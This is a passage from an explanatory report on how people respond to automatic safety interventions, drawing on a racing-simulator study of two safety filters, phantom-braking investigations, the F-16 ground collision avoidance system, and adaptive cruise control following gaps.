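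The operator's reaction may depend on whether she finds the reason for the intervention. For an experiment on cars, *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026) defines surprise as a short response to something unexpected whose cause soon becomes clear. In confusion, the cause stays unclear, and in frustration, the behaviour also blocks what the person is trying to do, sometimes repeatedly. If the supervisor walks over and sees the glass, her surprise ends. If she finds nothing, she is confused, and if the robot halts at the same spot every morning, she will probably become frustrated.

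In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) estimated from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that each pilot has about three such surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the reported cases put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots who had less flying experience, used more complex flight control modes, or worked duty periods of over eight hours.

*Models of Automation Surprise* uses the same survey to test whether a surprise damages trust. According to one theory, a single experience that contradicts the operator's expectations can reduce trust considerably. According to a rival theory, people revise their understanding of what the machine is doing and may trust it as much as before. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and only 9% rated their loss of trust in the upper half of a six-point scale.

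One pilot described an aircraft that could turn back towards the start of its approach after the crew programmed a new one. The pilot understood why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Trust may survive an event like this because the pilot can explain it almost immediately.

The survey supports the second theory for experienced professionals, but it relies on the pilots' memory and their own judgement of their trust. Most of the surprises probably did not involve a safety system that took control. Some answers also needed interpretation. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of cases, and the survey treats this as a sign that they did not understand the system, because aircraft systems are so reliable.

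A surprise can also do harm without reducing trust. Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) warn in *Startle Effect Management*, a report for the European aviation regulator, that startle and surprise can impair a pilot's performance in many ways. A last-moment intervention may therefore disturb the operator just when she has to deal with a hazard.

### Two safety filters on a race track

In their racing experiment, Oh and colleagues directly tested how the form of an intervention affects the person whose commands it changes. The 83 participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit, against a less powerful car that they were likely to try to overtake. Of these participants, 29 drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the last-resort filter, and 25 without a filter. Both filters used the same learned estimate of danger.

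All participants drove for five minutes without assistance, then for ten minutes with their group's filter or with none, and then for another five minutes without assistance. For the ten-minute session, the researchers told everyone only that they might receive help from an AI. The group without a filter therefore showed how people respond when they merely believe they may be getting help. Whenever a filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of its changes to the steering and pedals.

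The smooth filter intervened for 30.3% of the ten-minute session and the last-resort filter for 19.7%. But the smooth filter changed the driver's input less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, where each control runs from −1 to 1. These averages appear to include the time when the filters did nothing. If so, the average change during an intervention was about 0.6 with the smooth filter and 1.5 with the last-resort filter.

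Drivers with the smooth filter therefore had full control for less of the time, but the car stayed closer to their commands overall. They also felt more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter. The table shows how the smooth-filter group compared with the other two groups in the ten-minute session:

| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
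| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | Less often, not significant |
| Collisions | Fewer, not significant | Fewer, not significant |
| Confidence in driving safely | Significantly higher | Higher, not significant |
| Feeling of control | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Felt smoothness | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Measured jerkiness of the car | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
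| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Trust in the assistant | Significantly higher | Higher, not significant |
| Predictability of the assistant | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported |

The two filters differed most clearly in control, smoothness and satisfaction. Drivers with the last-resort filter reported less control and a less smooth drive than in their first, unassisted session. The experiment does not show that the smooth filter was safer than the last-resort filter.

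The evidence on trust is weaker. The smooth filter scored higher on trust than no filter, but this comparison means little because the drivers without a filter were rating an assistant that did not exist. Trust did not differ significantly between the smooth filter and the last-resort filter. Oh and colleagues suspect that drivers trusted the last-resort filter less because they could not anticipate it, but their data do not establish this.

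Drivers rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated its non-existent assistant. This is a poor comparison, since an assistant that never acts cannot surprise anyone. The questionnaire was also an unreliable measure of predictability. It used two statements, one describing the assistant's actions as predictable and the other as sometimes surprising. People who agreed with one should have disagreed with the other, but the two answers were almost unrelated. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.175, which for two statements corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7.

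The two statements may describe different experiences. A driver can know that the filter brakes before sharp corners and still be startled when it does, just as the pilot understood the aircraft's turn but was briefly surprised by it. Because the measure is so inconsistent, the experiment cannot show whether drivers found the smooth filter more predictable.

Oh and colleagues also conclude that the smooth filter did not reduce the feeling of control compared with having no filter. However, the unassisted group had the highest average score, and the groups were small. A simple comparison of 29 people with 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, so the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in the feeling of control.

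The final session tested for over-reliance by removing the filter. If drivers had left the hard parts to the filter, they should have learned less and driven worse without it. The unassisted group's average final lap time fell from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest with assistance, then slowed in the last session and finished slightly behind the unassisted group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

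A driver is likely to slow down somewhat when she loses a helpful filter, even if she has learned as much as everyone else. The comparison with the unassisted group in the last session is more informative, and that gap was small. Ten minutes is also a short time to become dependent on a system, so the result neither confirms nor rules out over-reliance.

The simulator did not move, so participants saw abrupt braking but did not feel it. This may have made the last-resort filter less unpleasant than it would be in a real car. Most participants had no racing experience. They averaged about 2.2 on a five-point scale where 2 means ordinary driving experience without racing. An expert who brakes late on purpose might dislike early corrections more than these drivers did.

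The participants also had no setting to adjust, because the researchers had fixed *α* at 0.3 for everyone. The experiment therefore shows the effect of how a system intervenes, but not the effect of letting people choose the setting. The smooth filter acted earlier, made smaller changes and took the driver's command into account, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences the drivers preferred.

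Small changes can still be unsafe. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who steers right around an obstacle while the machine plans to go left. Either path is safe, but a controller that averages the two commands may drive straight into the obstacle. The smooth filter reduces this danger by evaluating the command it will actually send to the car.

### False alarms and missed hazards

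An operator's response also depends on whether past interventions and warnings were right. Most experiments on this question use warnings, which leave the decision to the operator. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which in this narrower sense means carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people expect the next alarm to be false too. Missed hazards should reduce reliance, because people start checking for hazards themselves.

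*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested both effects with student pilots. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a substitute for flying. A display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft, and the pilot had to click on any that would come within 3 nautical miles. An automatic alert helped, but was right only about three-quarters of the time.

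In the first experiment, the simple version of the alert made 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts among 80 aircraft. In the second experiment, which used 12 new pilots, a lower threshold led to 16 false alarms and only 4 misses. The pilots in the second experiment were much better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft, with an average sensitivity of 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first. For someone who makes both kinds of error equally often, these values correspond to judging roughly 95% and 83% of aircraft correctly. The second group's error in the joystick task was also about 11% lower, presumably because they spent less time checking the traffic display.

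Pilots showed some sign of the expected reluctance to respond to alarms, taking longer to respond with the lower threshold when the joystick task was easy. But with the simple alert, the researchers' measures of compliance and reliance both rose in the second experiment, although the alert gave more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large improvement in detection.

The alert's accuracy may explain part of the result. In the first experiment, 36 of 46 alarms were correct (78%), compared with 42 of 58 (72%) in the second. The share of silent cases that were harmless rose from 71% to 82%. The pilots therefore had good reason to rely more on silence but only a weak reason to respond less to alarms.

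This balance would change if conflicts were rare. About half the aircraft in the experiments were on a conflicting course, far more than in normal traffic. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to very low thresholds when hazards are rare, because then most alarms are false.

Other experiments found mixed effects on the operator's main task. Wickens and Colcombe cite one study that also found that more misses made people worse at it (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) and two that did not (Levinthal and Wickens, 2005; Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007). Mixed results are plausible because fewer misses let the operator look away from the hazard display, but more false alarms interrupt her. Which effect is larger may depend on how often alarms sound and how long each one takes to check.

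In *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment*, Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues (2020) had 40 people supervise a robot in a virtual nuclear site. The experiment compared versions of the robot that were risk-averse, risk-neutral, risk-seeking or modelled on how humans treat risk. Participants could question the robot's decisions and then accept or change them, and their pay depended on performance.

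Participants trusted the risk-seeking robot significantly less than the other three, and their trust in those three did not differ significantly. In this task at least, extra caution did not noticeably reduce trust. Bridgwater and colleagues also found that the amount of questioning was not an accurate measure of trust. A supervisor may question a robot because she doubts it, or because she wants to understand a decision she expects to accept.

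These experiments suggest that people can tolerate false alarms when hazards are common and checking is easy. They provide less evidence about automatic interventions, because an operator can ignore a false warning, but needless braking has already slowed the car by the time the operator notices it.

### Cars and trucks that brake without a reason

Drivers of cars with driver assistance have reported sudden braking on clear roads, often called phantom braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated such reports for 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates. The agency received 1,182 complaints directly, and most of the other reports came from Tesla.

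In a typical complaint, the car was travelling at motorway speed with adaptive cruise control or a more advanced assistance system on. It lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s², which a driver would notice. Many of the complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

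NHTSA found no collisions. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring action, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem. The agency counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to the closing date.

These numbers do not measure how often phantom braking happened, because complaints rose when the investigation and related news stories drew attention to the problem, and some drivers who experienced it never complained. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) noted that the regulator does not verify complaints. One driver told the newspaper that her car braked randomly when traffic was coming towards her. She had noticed this pattern but did not know what triggered the braking, so it still seemed random to her.

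Some owners stopped using the system. In a complaint reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11471539*, a driver turned off cruise control after the third unexpected braking. The family drove for about six hours without it the next day and were reluctant to use it again soon. This single account is unverified, but it shows how nuisance interventions can lead a driver to stop relying on a system even when they cause no accident.

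Needless braking in heavy trucks may have had more serious consequences. In its inquiry into false emergency braking by Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, NHTSA counted 347 reports, including 24 crashes or fires and 13 incidents with injuries. One report described a fatal incident, although the same summary lists no deaths. The inquiry was still open in April 2026, when NHTSA requested more data from the manufacturer in *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026). The agency has also upgraded an inquiry into two Honda models after crashes with injuries, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*.

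The Tesla complaints concern braking by the cruise control and steering assistance, while the Daimler truck reports concern automatic emergency braking, which a vehicle uses to avoid an imminent crash. A designer who tolerates more needless interventions to catch more hazards has to consider how hard the vehicle brakes and how closely other vehicles follow it.

Most pilots in the survey kept their trust after a surprise, but some drivers who filed complaints stopped using the system. The two groups are hard to compare because the survey asked pilots in general about their latest surprise, whereas complaints come only from people upset enough to write. Pilots also have extensive training, and they often understood what the aircraft had done. There seems to be no representative survey of drivers' trust before and after unexpected braking.

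### Can an abrupt intervention be predictable?

A gentle intervention can be harder to predict than an abrupt one. Suppose a factory robot always stops abruptly at a yellow line on the floor. After watching it twice, a worker knows exactly where it will stop. Another robot slows down gently, but at a distance that depends on the lighting, its speed and its estimate of what each worker will do. The worker may never learn when this robot will slow down or by how much.

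A fixed rule helps only if the operator can see what it depends on. The last-resort filter on the race track followed a fixed rule, but its estimate of danger used 133 numbers, including the car's speed, the slip of its tyres and the position of the nearest opponent, so no driver could work out when it would intervene. Even in the simple case of a robot driving straight at a wall, a last-resort filter acts further from the wall at higher speeds, and the supervisor has to learn how much further.

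Ideally, researchers would test abruptness and unpredictability separately by comparing four versions of the same system, which would intervene either gently or abruptly, and at either a marked, constant place or a varying one. If drivers mainly dislike jolts, they should prefer both gentle versions. If they mainly dislike not knowing what will happen, they should prefer both versions that intervene at a constant place, including the abrupt one. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

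Among studies of robots that stop for people, the puzzle experiment by Pereira and colleagues comes closest to addressing this question. Its fixed-zone robot received higher safety ratings, which fits the idea that people value a simple rule. But that robot also stopped earlier and further away, which could explain the ratings by itself.

Other studies link predictability to feeling safe, but do not vary predictability on its own. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) tested 61 people with a robot that carries casualties to an ambulance. About half lay on or rode the robot as casualties, and the others watched as bystanders. The robot travelled autonomously at 0.3 or 0.75 m/s, or under remote control at 0.5 m/s. The researchers report that predictable and consistent behaviour made people feel significantly safer.

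However, the researchers changed only the speed and the type of control. Participants rated predictability and safety in the same questionnaires. Someone who felt safe for another reason, such as the robot's low speed, may also have rated the robot as more predictable.

The evidence on gentleness is also correlational. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis suggesting that drivers of a partially automated car felt less safe when its movement was jerkier. This pattern may be specific to the scenario studied, according to the paper. A jerky car may also be harder to predict, so the correlation cannot show whether jerkiness or unpredictability made drivers uneasy.

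Designers can improve an abrupt system without waiting for a definitive experiment. They can leave the stop as it is and show the operator in advance where it will happen, for example as a line on the supervisor's map that moves outwards as the robot speeds up. This does not reduce task progress, and it would also show whether the robot has detected the glass door. The arrows in the racing simulator were less useful because they appeared only once the filter was acting.

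### Relearning when a system will act

What an operator has learned about a system's timing applies only to the setting at which she learned it. In the wall example, lowering *α* from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the robot start to slow 10 metres from the forbidden zone instead of 2. A supervisor who is used to the later slowdown may well think that a sensor has failed, especially if she changed the setting to solve a different problem.

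A change in the other direction can be more confusing. If a colleague raises *α* from 0.02 to 0.1 between shifts, the supervisor expects the robot to slow at 10 metres, but it doesn't slow for another four seconds. She may take over although the filter is working as designed. If the colleague has instead cut the forbidden zone from 2 metres to 10 centimetres, the supervisor may leave the robot alone near a fragile machine, relying on a clearance that no longer exists. This can cause an accident, whereas an unexpectedly large margin usually causes annoyance.

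Aviation has a similar problem, because an aircraft's automation responds differently depending on its mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well pilots understood and tracked the flight management system, the computer that helps them follow a planned route. De Boer and Hurts found an association between more complex modes and more frequent surprises, which suggests that each additional setting may have a drawback, even if every setting is useful by itself.

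How fast an operator learns the system's new behavior after changing a setting depends on how often the system intervenes. A supervisor whose robot stops for one approach in three will see the new pattern within a day, but a driver whose emergency brake activates once a year may never have learned the previous pattern. When interventions are rare, the operator needs another way to learn, such as a demonstration in a safe place right after the change.

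In the evacuation experiment, Pandey and colleagues found that the participants the robot carried felt less safe with repeated exposure. The experiment did not change any safety settings between trials, and no study seems to have measured how long operators take to relearn a system's timing after a margin changes.

The need to relearn is a reason to change settings rarely and in steps large enough to notice. It also counts against adaptive margins that change without the operator's knowledge, and against software updates that alter what a familiar preset does. After Tesla's updates in early 2022, for instance, an owner who had learned to hold a foot ready over the accelerator near shadows had to find out by driving whether this was still necessary.

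## What did fighter pilots do with an adjustable collision-avoidance system?

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when a crash into the ground is about to become unavoidable, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. Most F-16 pilots will probably never need it to intervene. The US Air Force began installing it in September 2014. Pilots can choose between two safety margins or turn the system off.

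The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented or unconscious. Mayer's *Symposium presents case study in saving lives* reports that 87 F-16s and 69 people were lost this way between 1979 and Auto GCAS's entry into service. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes a Defense Department analysis from 2005–06, which found that the accident rate had stayed the same even though the armed forces had added numerous ground warning systems.

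### A recovery at the last moment

Auto GCAS is a last-resort filter. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The software predicts the aircraft's path, builds a profile of the ground nearby and compares the two. If it finds an imminent threat, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

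The software continually predicts the escape path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began immediately. The pilot can keep diving until that path, rather than the dive itself, touches a buffer above the terrain, at which point the recovery starts.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit told him to pull up and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to research cited by Altunkaya and Özkol, such a blackout incapacitates a pilot for a total of 28 seconds, so no warning could have been early enough to help him.

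### Why preventing the crash came third

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

The order of the requirements means that the system does not act when acting might be dangerous or unwelcome. The first requirement rules out a recovery when a supporting part has failed, because if the navigation system failed, for example, the software might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also rules out recoveries during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and it lets the pilot interrupt a recovery. Under the second requirement, the system must not act during landings, and the pilot must be able to select the level of protection or turn it off.

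Each of these rules causes the system to miss some hazards. It does not help a pilot who flies into the ground just after a sensor fails, for example, although it might have saved him. The designers accepted this because pilots normally fly competently, and an unwanted 5 g pull near another aircraft or a runway can cause an accident.

### How engineers measured a nuisance

To prevent nuisance interventions, the engineers first had to find out when pilots themselves would pull up. In flight tests in the 1990s, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing and their anxiety. The anxiety rating helped identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

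The engineers expressed the results as the time available, which is how long the pilot could still wait before the strongest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. They did not count a recovery as a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available.

Earlier projects had defined nuisances by height above the ground, but the time a given height leaves before impact depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. The student's aircraft was losing about 900 feet per second, so it would have lost about 1,350 feet during a delay of 1.5 seconds. An aircraft in a gentle descent of 50 feet per second loses only 75 feet in the same time.

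The limit also explains why the engineers chose an automatic recovery over a better warning. Niedober and colleagues report that an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery. A useful warning must sound at least that long before the last moment to begin a recovery, which is too early by the 1.5-second standard. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time. This argument assumes that pilots object to an early warning as much as to an early takeover, which the flight tests did not measure separately. However, pilots did turn off older warning systems because of nuisance warnings.

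Pilots expect a recovery to be aggressive as well as late. Niedober and colleagues believe the 1.5-second limit applies to all aircraft, since the calculation of the last possible recovery already accounts for how well each one can turn and climb. But the limit is based on what military test pilots found comfortable, and an amateur pilot with passengers might want to pull up much sooner.

### "Norm" and "min"

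Auto GCAS needs buffers because its map, position estimate and prediction all contain errors. The "norm" preset has buffers that are adequate for most flying. The "min" preset has the smallest possible buffers, which let a pilot fly low without nuisance recoveries but provide less protection.

A simple calculation shows why one buffer does not suit both kinds of flying. Over flat ground, a buffer makes the recovery start earlier by roughly its height divided by the rate of descent. The table uses invented buffers of 200 and 50 feet, since the real sizes do not appear to be public:

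| Rate of descent | Earlier start with 200 feet | Earlier start with 50 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 900 feet per second | 0.2 s | 0.06 s |
| 200 feet per second | 1 s | 0.25 s |
| 50 feet per second | 4 s | 1 s |

In a steep dive, the larger buffer uses little of the 1.5 seconds, so it adds protection with almost no drawback. In a shallow descent, the same buffer starts the recovery 4 seconds early, which the pilot will consider a nuisance. The smaller buffer avoids this but tolerates less error. If the map shows a ridge 80 feet lower than it really is, a recovery planned to clear it by 50 feet will hit it, but one planned to clear it by 200 feet will not.

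In an early test version, the pilot selected a minimum height above the terrain for each mission, according to FlightGlobal. The version that entered service has the two presets instead. Pilots have less freedom to match the margin to a mission, but they cannot enter an extreme value, and engineers can test both presets thoroughly.

There seem to be no public figures on how often pilots use each mode, when they switch modes or how often they turn the system off. We therefore don't know whether pilots return to "norm" after a low-level flight or leave the aircraft in "min" because it interferes less, and we can't tell from Auto GCAS's record whether they choose their margin well.

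There is a little more evidence on the off switch. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off helped pilots trust it. In one of the studies they cite, a pilot predicted that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. Pilots may be more willing to try an automatic system if they know they can turn it off. But both findings concern what pilots said, not what they did with the switch in service.

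### What test pilots said about trust

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a case study in 2012–2014, before Auto GCAS entered service. The researchers surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots, who had a median of 2.5 years of experience with the system, and observed flight tests and social gatherings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and its use of a manoeuvre they had learned themselves, levelling the wings and pulling up.

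Many of the pilots liked to see an automatic recovery coming. On the head-up display, two arrowheads called chevrons move in from the sides as a possible collision approaches, and they meet when the recovery begins. A pilot who sees them converging can pull up first. The chevrons make an abrupt recovery easier to predict, but they don't make it gentler or earlier.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) reports that most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the system's engineers and managers, and that some had trusted the system more before flying it because of this. The pilots were also more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it.

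Rumours had the opposite effect. Some people said a crash showed that Auto GCAS did not work, although the aircraft did not have the system installed. Others believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system with a similar name. Several pilots thought it would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves, which could lead them to turn it off.

Eleven pilots graphed their trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. Most began by trusting it less than they thought it deserved. With experience they moved closer to the ideal line, but they ended slightly below it. Because the pilots supplied both values, the graph can show that their trust matched their own opinion of the system, but not whether that opinion was correct.

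Asked how much automation they would accept, about two-thirds of the pilots chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. In a parallel study, 80% of the 15 engineers chose the same level. The pilots' answer is striking because fighter pilots have a reputation for wanting to stay in control. However, the respondents had helped to develop and test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive.

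Pilots in ordinary squadrons might react differently. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year field study of such pilots, with visits to air bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and a large survey in the system's first year of service. In an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, trust depended on the pilot's characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system and the situation, broadly as earlier research on automation would predict. A survey of attitudes does not show how pilots behave in practice.

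### Did pilots fly lower?

A pilot who expects the aircraft to save him might take more risks, which would offset some of the safety the system adds. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto GCAS would change the way they fly. One reported that he had flown lower and felt more comfortable doing so.

The chevrons could encourage this, because they show how close the pilot is to the last safe moment. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the display off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted it on. Koltai and colleagues suggested a simulator experiment to compare the altitudes of pilots who see the chevrons and pilots who do not.

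Flying lower can be a legitimate use of the system. A fighter may be safer from enemy radar near the ground, and a pilot with a reliable backup may reasonably accept less clearance. The danger is that pilots start using the recovery as part of normal flying, although its designers assumed they would fly as before. The system would then have to act far more often, and its rare failures would matter more.

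Three comments from test pilots cannot show how common this behaviour is. No public study seems to have compared the altitudes that squadron pilots flew before and after they received the system.

### Aircraft saved and lost

Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, has published the highest count of saves. Its undated page *Auto GCAS*, still online in August 2026, credits the system with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The page describes plans for 2019 and 2020, so the count may be out of date. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An earlier AFRL notice gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.

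Counting an incident as a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. The evidence is strong in the 2016 case because the pilot was unconscious and the recording shows the dive. Some of the other cases may be less certain, because a disoriented pilot might have noticed the danger and pulled up in time. Still, an F-16 that reaches the last possible moment to pull up is very likely to crash without the system.

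AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. This figure appears to come from the design work, in which engineers estimated how many past accidents the system would have prevented. It is not a success rate in service, which would require a count of the crashes that the system should have prevented but did not. There seems to be no published total of those crashes.

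Some crashes happened before the aircraft had Auto GCAS, or in situations where it would not have acted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing the system. One became disoriented during an intercept mission and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. The other lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East. The second crash might have happened even with Auto GCAS on board, because the system is not allowed to perform recoveries during landings.

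### Why pilots accepted a late intervention

In the racing simulator, drivers felt more in control and more satisfied with the smooth filter than with the last-resort filter. F-16 pilots seem to have accepted their aircraft's last-resort filter. The two results are compatible because the filters acted under very different conditions.

The two systems differed most in how often they acted. The last-resort filter in the simulator was active for about a fifth of the session, so drivers kept feeling it take over. According to Lockheed Martin, more than 600 F-16s carry Auto GCAS. If they had all carried it for ten years, 12 saves would be about one per 500 aircraft-years. Some recoveries may not have counted as saves, so the total may be higher, but a pilot will still rarely feel one. An unpleasant jolt matters much less if it comes once in a career and saves the pilot's life.

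How a pilot reacts to a correction also depends on the pilot's condition. The racing drivers were awake and trying to steer, whereas Auto GCAS is meant for pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or too busy to notice the ground. An unconscious pilot isn't aware of losing control, but an alert pilot deliberately flying low through a valley would notice even a gentle early correction and see it as interference with the mission.

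Fighter pilots also knew the manoeuvre from their training and could watch the chevrons converge, whereas the drivers in the simulator had no such advance notice. Fighter pilots do not seem to have compared Auto GCAS with a smooth filter in any experiment. The two may differ less than they appear to, since the smooth filter that Altunkaya and Özkol tuned for a simulated F-16 also recovers late and aggressively.

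Designers of other systems cannot simply copy the late timing. It worked in the F-16 because hazards were rare, the software could predict the recovery accurately and the ground does not move. A warehouse robot near people has none of these advantages. It has to stop many times a day, and waiting until the last moment means relying on a prediction that may be wrong because people change direction.

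### Light aircraft

Private pilots also fly into the ground, and several projects have tried to adapt the technology for them. In 2015, NASA asked pilots to evaluate a smartphone app that gave warnings and guidance based on the military system (General Aviation News, *NASA tests ground collision avoidance technology at Oshkosh*, 2015). A committee of RTCA, an aviation standards body, also recommended a voluntary awareness tool based on NASA's technology, partly because it would raise no regulatory issues (RTCA, *January Plenaries*). Such tools are easier to introduce than automatic recovery, but they cannot help an unconscious pilot.

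Garmin's Autoland can take control of a light aircraft in an emergency, fly it to an airport and land it. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that in its first real emergency, the system engaged automatically when the cabin air in a twin-engine turboprop became too thin. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but they let the system finish the flight because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains. A single case proves little, but it suggests that conscious pilots may accept even a long takeover when the situation would be hard to handle themselves.

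Needless recoveries are still a problem for automatic ground recovery in light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a system that NASA had designed for these aircraft. It protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. The researchers then used position data from over 8,000 real flights to calculate when the system would have intervened. More than 30% of the flights would have had at least one needless recovery, especially near airports.

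Light aircraft spend much of their time in manoeuvres that an automatic pull-up would disrupt. Pilots practise landings by touching the runway and taking off again, and they rehearse emergency landings by descending towards a field. Software that has no information about the pilot's intention can mistake either for the start of a crash. Errors in the recorded altitude caused some of the needless recoveries, so the true rate may be lower than 30%, but it would still have to be far lower to match what fighter pilots demanded.

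Flight tests gave a better result. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations in 53 flights with an experimental system built on NASA's software, including flights at 500 feet and near airports. At the rate Hook and colleagues found, about 16 of those flights would have had a nuisance activation. The software may have been better tuned, or the test flights may have included fewer of the manoeuvres that cause these activations. LeClair and colleagues argue that manufacturers could now certify such a system by connecting it to existing autopilots, while Hook and colleagues conclude that the version they tested needs further tuning first.

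## What happens when drivers choose how assertively a car drives?

Drivers who choose how assertively a car drives have far less training than F-16 pilots, who train for years before choosing between their two presets. A driver's wrong choice can also endanger people who had no say in it, whereas a pilot's mainly endangers the pilot. The most familiar setting for drivers is the following gap of adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car behind slower traffic.

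### The following gap

Manufacturers define the gap to the car ahead in seconds, so the distance grows with speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a 1-second gap is 30 metres and a 2-second gap is 60 metres.

The gap gives the car behind time to react. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², and the driver behind brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds. She stops in time with a 2-second gap, but with a 1-second gap she hits the other car while travelling about 38 km/h faster than it. The cruise control may not be able to stop the car in time by itself, because designers limit how hard it brakes. If it reacts in half a second but brakes at only 3.5 m/s², it needs a gap of 79 metres, which is more than either setting provides, so the driver or the emergency brake has to brake harder.

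A longer gap delays the driver very little. Behind the same car, she arrives one second later with a 2-second gap than with a 1-second gap. She loses more time when other cars move into the space, because the cruise control drops back each time to restore the gap. Even ten of them delay her by only a little over 20 seconds. The effect on road capacity is larger. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 m/s, a lane can carry about 3,100 cars an hour with 1-second gaps and 1,700 with 2-second gaps.

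In an early field study, *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test*, Fancher, Ervin and colleagues (1998) lent cars with intelligent cruise control to 108 drivers in Michigan, who could choose following gaps from about 1 to 2 seconds. Younger drivers tended to choose short gaps and older drivers long ones. With the system on, people spent less time very close to the car ahead than when they controlled the speed themselves. This doesn't show that the system made them more cautious, because it offered no gap below about 1 second and drivers decided when to switch it on, perhaps mostly in light traffic.

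Drivers may accept much shorter gaps if a system can respond faster. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues had 16 drivers use ordinary adaptive cruise control and a version that also received radio messages from the car ahead. With the second version, which offered gaps as short as 0.6 seconds, drivers chose gaps about half as long as with the first. They used the faster response to drive closer instead of keeping it as an extra safety margin. The designers intended this, since shorter gaps let a road carry more cars.

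### Do drivers use up the added safety?

Traffic researchers call it behavioural adaptation when people respond to a safer car or road in a way its designers did not intend. A driver with better brakes might follow more closely, and a driver whose car keeps its own distance might look at her phone. The test pilot who flew lower because he had Auto GCAS described a similar change.

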